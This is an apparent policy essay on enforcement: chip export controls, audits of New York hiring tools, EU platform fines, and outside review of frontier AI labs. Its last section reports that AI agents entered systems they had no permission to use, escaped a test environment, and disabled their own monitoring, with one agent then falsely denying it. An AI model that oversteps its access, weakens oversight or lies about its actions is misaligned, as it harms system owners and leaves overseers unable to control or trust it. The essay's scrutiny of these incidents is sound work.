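The bureau checks on exported goods mainly by sending someone to see whether they are where the buyer said they would be. In the year to September 2025, it completed 1,840 of these "end-use checks" in 73 countries, only 54 of them before the goods were shipped. The rest could reveal that goods were missing but came too late to stop the shipment. Similarly, IBAMA's officers often used to reach a clearing after the tractors had gone.

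Officers posted at embassies and consulates did 88% of the checks, or about 1,620. The head of the bureau told Congress in July 2026 that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). If the number was similar the year before, each official averaged about 65 checks that year. These checks covered every kind of controlled product, not just chips.

Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 posts in 2026, and the government asked for $301 million and 669 posts in 2027, including 65 officials overseas. Kessler had a reason to stress the workload when asking for money, but the details of the request suggest that the complaint was sincere. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, the request sought 290 more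 agents but only 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases, so the bureau seems to think that it needs investigators more than leads.

GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and that its positions rose from 403 to 585. Over the last two of those years, however, the chip rules made its job much harder.

The table lists the available figures in order, from detection to sanction. Most of them cover all controlled goods, because the bureau does not report AI chips separately.

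| Step | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,840 | All goods, year to September 2025 |
| Checks that found a problem | Not in the annual report | |
| Leads received and investigations opened | Not in the annual report | |
| Warning letters | 455 | All goods, same year |
| Detentions and seizures | 705 and 232 | All goods, same year |
| Civil cases completed | 53 | All goods, same year |
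| Criminal convictions | 65 | All goods, same year |
| People charged with smuggling semiconductors | 17 | January 2025 to November 2026 |
| Guilty pleas | 2 | Faisal's four AI chip cases |

We cannot divide one row by another to get a response rate, since a seizure may follow a tip from a competitor rather than a check. Kessler's testimony suggests that many leads go nowhere because no investigator is free. Other violations may never produce a lead, if officers rarely visit the right building. To see where most cases are lost, we would need to know how often a check finds a problem and how often the bureau then opens a case, but both figures are missing.

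The convictions also make enforcement look stronger than it is for chips. The bureau's list for 2025 includes people who trafficked drugs, sold guns illegally or falsified export papers for stolen cars. The bureau also sent nearly nine warning letters for every civil case it completed. Harrington showed that a warning can work if companies expect a much harsher penalty the next time, so this ratio doesn't necessarily mean that enforcement is weak. Whether companies expect one depends on what happened to those that ignored a letter, which the annual report does not cover.

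### Record fines, but rarely for AI chips

The bureau's monetary penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler presented the increase as proof that companies could no longer treat violations as a cost of doing business.

Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, but $95 million of the total was a single penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which had supplied chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Without that penalty, the total would have been about $13 million. In February 2026 the bureau announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment. It also reached a $36 million settlement in a case involving Bosch.

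None of these three cases was about finished AI chips, and they are weak evidence of how fast the bureau works today. Kharon (2026), which analyses sanctions and export risks, described the penalties of early 2026 as the end of long investigations, almost all of them into sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020.

Delays matter because the government has only five years to bring a case. Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports that David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, asked Congress in February 2026 to extend the limit to ten years. Peters has also asked for a higher limit on civil penalties. That limit is usually about $374,000 per violation, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), but the total penalty can be far larger, as it was for Applied Materials.

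Higher fines would probably deter a large manufacturer more than a smuggler. A front company set up to buy one shipment of chips has few assets to lose, so its owners are more likely to fear prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still have an incentive to focus on fines. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). If Congress judges the agents by the money they bring in, they will have a reason to put rich companies that made a mistake ahead of smugglers with little money.

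Smugglers of AI chips have mostly faced criminal charges instead. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men in the $2.5 billion case, which allegedly involved intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They could face up to 20 years in prison. On 1 October agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). In each of the four cases that Faisal describes, someone bought the hardware legally in the United States and diverted it further down the chain. Sellers' checks on their customers are therefore important, and in October 2026 US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

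### Two years on Megaspeed

The best-documented investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. The Commerce Department and Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation |
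| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| October 2025 | The New York Times reports on the investigation |
| 12 November 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive amid a controversy over the company's China business and his links to Megaspeed's former chief executive |
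| 16 November 2026 | The two departments publish their statement, and Commerce issues a new rule |

No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Commerce had opened its investigation at least 22 months earlier. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it may be right. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, though they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

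Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed without a court order by the month after investigators asked for its records. This somewhat supports the idea that compute is a chokepoint, because a supplier can impose a serious loss on a customer long before prosecutors are ready. But the cutoff did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

The government's other main response was the rule of 16 November, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal. The rule adds controls on advanced chips and on remote access to computing power in foreign data centres. It affects Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 but issued the rule only after the scandal, so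 publicity may have made officials act sooner, as it did with Chinese pollution regulators. However, the law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so the department had probably been working on it before the scandal.

The rule exempts some companies with American headquarters, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes. This could be a weakness if the exemption is based only on a company's address and not also on who owns it. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

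### Which chips does the government want to stop?

In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had written to extend chip controls to much of the world. A lack of inspectors cannot explain this change, which was one of the biggest in what the bureau tried to prevent. The bureau did not formally remove the rule, and a year later it had to remind exporters that older licence requirements still applied (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026)).

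That reminder, on 31 May 2026, concerned the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Standard reported that these subsidiaries may have been getting the best American chips for almost a year. The bureau replied that it had only clarified a requirement in force since 2023. If so, exporters may have broken the rule on a large scale while the bureau did little about it. If the rule was unclear, the bureau could have published the same guidance much earlier, without extra agents. If the industry source's figure is right, more chips got through because of this one ambiguity than in all five smuggling cases above.

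The government also decided to allow some sales to China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could ship its H200 chip there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licences covering the H200 and similar or weaker chips, and the bureau now considers each application on its merits. Yet the bureau's annual report lists a restriction on the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, among its 2025 achievements.

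A government may reasonably allow chip sales to China because it would rather have Chinese companies buy American chips than develop their own. Allowing a sale is not a failure to enforce the law, but it makes the remaining rules harder to enforce. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the bureau needs more resources to monitor licence conditions. Once some H200s are in China legally, finding one there no longer proves that anybody broke the law.

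The same administration charged 17 people with smuggling semiconductors and asked Congress to more than double the enforcement unit's budget. In Brazil under Bolsonaro, by contrast, IBAMA left most of its inspection money unspent. The US government seems willing to punish smugglers, but it has been much less consistent about which chips it wants to keep from China. That inconsistency may matter as much as the number of inspectors to a company considering an illegal sale, because that kind of sale might be legal by the time anyone investigates.

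### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make diversion easier to detect. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

The mechanism could be an inspection of the building, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the department would choose the mechanism and one would be enough. That version also requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the department wide discretion.

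These options would improve detection by very different amounts. A statement from the company has the same weakness as Gujarat's pollution audits, because whoever supplies the information may have something to hide. Inspections are more reliable, but the bill calls them "periodic", and Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that companies could move incriminating equipment off site before inspectors arrive. Rehman says that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is still sound, since American cities polluted more on days when they knew the monitors were off.

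The strictest option is a signal from the chip. For example, a server at a known location can send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage or in another country.

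In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association's members have good reason to be more sceptical in public than in private, so its claim deserves some suspicion, but Foster also has a reason to say tracking is feasible, because he wants the bill to pass.

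Others object to how Congress might pass the bill. As of early December 2026, it was not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due that month. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the defence bill in a form that would not harm the chip industry. Rehman, by contrast, worries that a year is too long for the department to wait when AI is advancing so quickly.

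### More alerts for the same investigators

Suppose Congress passes the bill, the department chooses location signals, and American companies have a million tracked chips abroad. If 1% of the chips fail a check each year, the bureau would receive 10,000 alerts a year. At its 2025 rate of 1,840 visits a year, it could follow up fewer than one in five, even if it stopped inspecting every other kind of export. Smugglers might face much the same risk as before. The bureau would also have a record of thousands of possible violations it had not investigated, which would be embarrassing but would not deter anyone by itself.

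The strongest argument for location checks is that they would replace some work as well as create it. Chips sit in large data centres, so 10,000 alerts might come from only a few hundred buildings. An address with 2,000 chips unaccounted for would be an obvious priority, and customers whose chips all responded promptly would seldom need a visit. DETER alerts helped IBAMA in this way by showing where to send its limited number of officers, and Gujarat's regulator likewise achieved more with inspections it targeted itself than with random ones. If the US bureau's visits are now close to random, better information could help as much as a large increase in staff.

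Some responses would not need a visit. Nvidia could suspend deliveries to any customer with missing chips until the customer explained where they were, as it stopped selling to Megaspeed. This would resemble IBAMA's remote embargoes. It would work best against companies that want to keep buying chips for years, and worst against a front company whose owners planned to abandon it after one order.

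Chip smuggling is also harder to investigate than illegal clearing because chips can be moved. A DETER alert gives the coordinates of the violation, and the cleared land will still be there when an officer arrives. A failed location check shows only that a chip may not be where it should be. An investigator who goes to the address may find an empty rack, and will then need sales records, witnesses and usually the help of a foreign police force to trace the chip. Precise alerts would save the bureau many wasted trips, but the remaining investigations would be slow.

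## What happened when cities and researchers audited algorithms

An official looking for smuggled chips often doesn't know which building they are in. New York City officials have a similar problem with hiring software. They can tell from a published audit which employer uses the software, but they have no list of the employers that should have published one.

### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an auditor to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group of applicants, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from the city's rules, a tool that screens résumés selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations of sex and race. If the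 tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The employer must post the ratios and the number of applicants on its website before using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 was for Native American and Alaska Native women, who were 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could have omitted it. The exemption has a fair statistical reason, since selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, but it also means that the law reveals least about the smallest groups.

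Each employer decides whether the law applies to it. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a new violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. An employer that also failed to notify applicants could owe more, because each missing notice is a separate violation.

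### 391 employers and 18 audits

For the study, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 a notice (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices.

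These figures are not compliance rates, because an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot tell why. The employer may use no hiring software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or sent its notices by email, where the students would not have seen them. It may also be breaking the law. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance".

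They also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers already known to have posted audits, which probably raised the 5% figure. Audits seem to have remained scarce. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) tried to collect every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116.

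The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

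The law changed some employers' behaviour without any fines. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had begun to avoid the tools altogether. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether people made the same decisions more fairly than the tools did, and the law does not require anyone to measure how fairly people decide.

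### The state checks the city's work

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But an applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved, and is unlikely to know whether the employer gave it enough weight for the law to apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read their files and called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer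 that had supposedly broken the law.

The state auditors also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data, and how the companies posted the results. City officials had not used their own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

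The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. All 32 had already published audits, and the department took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. This meant it checked employers that had made some effort to comply, and those that had published nothing were unlikely to be checked.

In its reply, the department said that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is a weak defence, because a department that receives few complaints and seldom looks for violations will have little evidence of them whether or not they are common.

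The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found.

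*Null Compliance* reports that the law does not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, since the law lets the city go to court over violations and does not mention complaints. If so, the department chose to wait for complaints, and a new commissioner can change that policy.

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that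 are hard to cancel, so it can't give hiring audits its full attention. More staff will help only if some of them look for employers that have published nothing.

### Naming companies without a regulator

The best-known case of an audit changing companies' products involved no regulator. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They named the companies, Microsoft, IBM and China's Megvii (maker of Face++), and reported that all three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

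Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

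All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's rate in 2018 was about as high as the worst rates in 2017, although its software made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

The comparison would be stronger if Raji and Buolamwini had 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos. Without them, we can't tell whether those companies had also been improving, from an even worse start. The companies also weren't chosen at random. But three companies made large improvements on the same weakness within months of hearing about it, which would be unlikely if the audit had played no part.

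Amazon disputed the later findings, arguing that the test did not reflect how customers used its product. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but the protests make it impossible to say how much of the companies' withdrawal the audits caused.

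Several conditions made it easier for publicity to work in this case. Companies could reduce the errors by training on more varied photographs, and more accurate software is easier to sell. The researchers had given every company's software the same test, so anyone could compare the results. They didn't need the companies' permission to run it, because the companies sold access to their software online.

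### An audit law with large fines

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal goods, and to undergo an independent audit every year. Each platform chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's pollution audits. But the European Commission can also investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

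In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, for selling misleading "verified" badges, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. By prohibiting such obstruction, the Act protects some of the outside scrutiny that New York does not guarantee.

Larger fines followed. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). AliExpress has 193 million users in the EU (South China Morning Post, *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products*, 2026), so the fine, then the largest under the Act, came to less than €3 per user.

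Another marketplace, Temu, had to produce an action plan after a €200 million fine. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan in October 2026. Temu promised to analyse its risks properly, measure whether its countermeasures work and examine whether its recommendations promote illegal goods. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. It is too early to tell whether shoppers will see fewer illegal products.

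The Commission opened its cases against X and AliExpress before platforms published their first audits under the Act in late 2024, so the audits did not start the investigations behind these penalties, though they may have supplied evidence later. The European record is therefore better evidence that investigations by a regulator work than that compulsory audits do.

A case against Meta shows that a yearly report may achieve little by itself. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to deal adequately with fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. Meta also wrote these assessments itself, and a hostile outsider's report might have embarrassed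 it more. But if the Commission is right, Meta identified the problem year after year without doing enough about it.

### When publishing the truth is the expensive choice

Financial incentives may explain the difference between Meta and the facial-analysis companies. More accurate facial analysis is a better product, whereas platforms earn money from fraudulent advertisements until somebody removes them. Publicity is most likely to be enough when the company gains from fixing the problem, as it does with some methane leaks. Otherwise, a regulator needs to act on the audit's findings.

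New York's Local Law 144 may also penalize an employer with a biased tool for obeying it. The compliance formula counts publicity as a loss from breaking the rules, but here the loss could come from publishing the audit, because a ratio below 0.8 could help federal regulators or rejected applicants build a discrimination case. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that screened out older applicants. If an employer sees a 1% chance of paying New York's theoretical maximum for a year, its expected fine for hiding an audit is about $5,500, so a cautious lawyer might well advise it not to publish.

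Raising the fine would not help much while the city cannot tell which employers the law covers. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer gives it, and that employers send their audits to a central repository. If employers also had to register the tools they use, an official could find missing audits without a site visit, much as IBAMA finds illegal clearings. Some employers would fail to register, but that would itself be a violation, and the software companies' customer lists could reveal it.

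The study also suggests a minimum impact ratio. This would give bad audits a definite consequence, but it would also be another reason for employers to hide them, so it would work best once the city could find the missing audits.

Outside researchers could do some of this work if they had access to the tools. Buolamwini and her colleagues could test facial analysis software because anyone with an internet connection could buy it. They could not have tested software that runs only on an employer's private applicant files, or an AI model that its developer has not released. In those cases, an outsider needs either the company's permission or a law that requires the company to give access.

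## Outside scrutiny of frontier AI companies and what followed it

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) read unpublished documents and question its staff. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI. It cannot fine Anthropic or delay a model's release, so its reviews show what experts can achieve when a company agrees to give them access and nobody has to act on what they find.

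### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and gives its evidence. Its February 2026 report rated the risk from models that automate research "very low", partly because of a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to prove much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, and agreed with it only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

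METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so criticism could at least improve what the company wrote. Something similar had happened in March, when METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by AI models and received a new version three weeks after the first.

The next risk report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" (see the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). On 20 October, METR published a review of that part by its staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic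 harm. If they are right, the risk will rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR's larger project was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified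 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a more awkward finding for Anthropic, the difference between its public report and the private version that METR read. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The two versions don't contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would not have guessed how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

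This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work probably contributed, though Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion from its own data. American securities law lets investors sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, so Anthropic had more to lose from an incomplete statement there than in a risk report.

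Meeting the threshold did not force Anthropic to stop. The company had already dropped its commitment to slow down or halt unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends that change as necessary for flexibility. METR's findings therefore led, at most, to a more accurate public statement, and nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding what should happen next.

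### Evidence that readers could not check

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

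Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and the company decides what to remove. A regulator with a duty of secrecy could read the redacted evidence without passing it to competitors, as bank examiners do with a bank's loan book.

METR's terms improved over the year. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any redactions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company laptops, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Akinai (2026) reported in Japan's *Nihon Jiji Shimbun* that the company cannot veto publication of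 their risk analysis. Anthropic decides which terms to offer, and it could offer worse ones next year.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

OpenAI came under outside scrutiny less willingly. In 2026 several of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into computer systems they had no permission to use.

A swarm of AI agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks. In June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about the breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

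The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' maximum hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency. The law firm Sparke Helmore says that the models escaped the test environment and that OpenAI reported the break-in on 21 July. But people familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

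A government may not know that an AI agent has breached its own systems. When the Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about Hugging Face on 24 July, an OpenAI agent had already breached an Australian government portal. The government did not find out until September.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*, most of them from May or June. It may have discovered many of them late, by searching old records, or it may have known and waited. Outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was poor monitoring or slow disclosure. In the Medicare case the delay was about three months, whereas DETER's alerts reach IBAMA within days.

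On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are more worrying than the wiki, because a company that relies on its own monitoring to find incidents will miss those that happen while the monitoring is off.

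It was also unclear who could punish anyone. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning new rules. Existing hacking laws don't fit the case well because liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and no OpenAI employee seems to have picked the target.

### How a request for records uncovered a fourth incident

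On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during three cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet, while Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected.

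METR had not yet reviewed these transcripts and had made no threats. Preparing records for an outsider was enough to reveal an incident that Anthropic had overlooked for about seven months. This is a small piece of evidence but an unusually clear one, because the company itself explains how the incident was discovered.

The company also changed its account of the cause. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it had called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These faults are harder to repair than a misconfigured test.

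Outside testers can themselves cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. In one case, an agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Cai in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. It deserves credit for publishing its mistake, but a law requiring more outside testing would also need rules for the testers.

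### Three days from launch to withdrawal

In one case, a government acted within days. Anthropic launched its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them, and they returned on 1 July.

The same department investigated Megaspeed over chips for at least 22 months, and no one brought charges. Anthropic's case was different partly because the department did not have to find anything. Anthropic is a known American company that runs its models on servers it controls, so one order was enough. In the compliance formula, the chance of action and the chance that the sanction holds were both close to 1 in Anthropic's case, as advocates of compute controls predict for a chokepoint.

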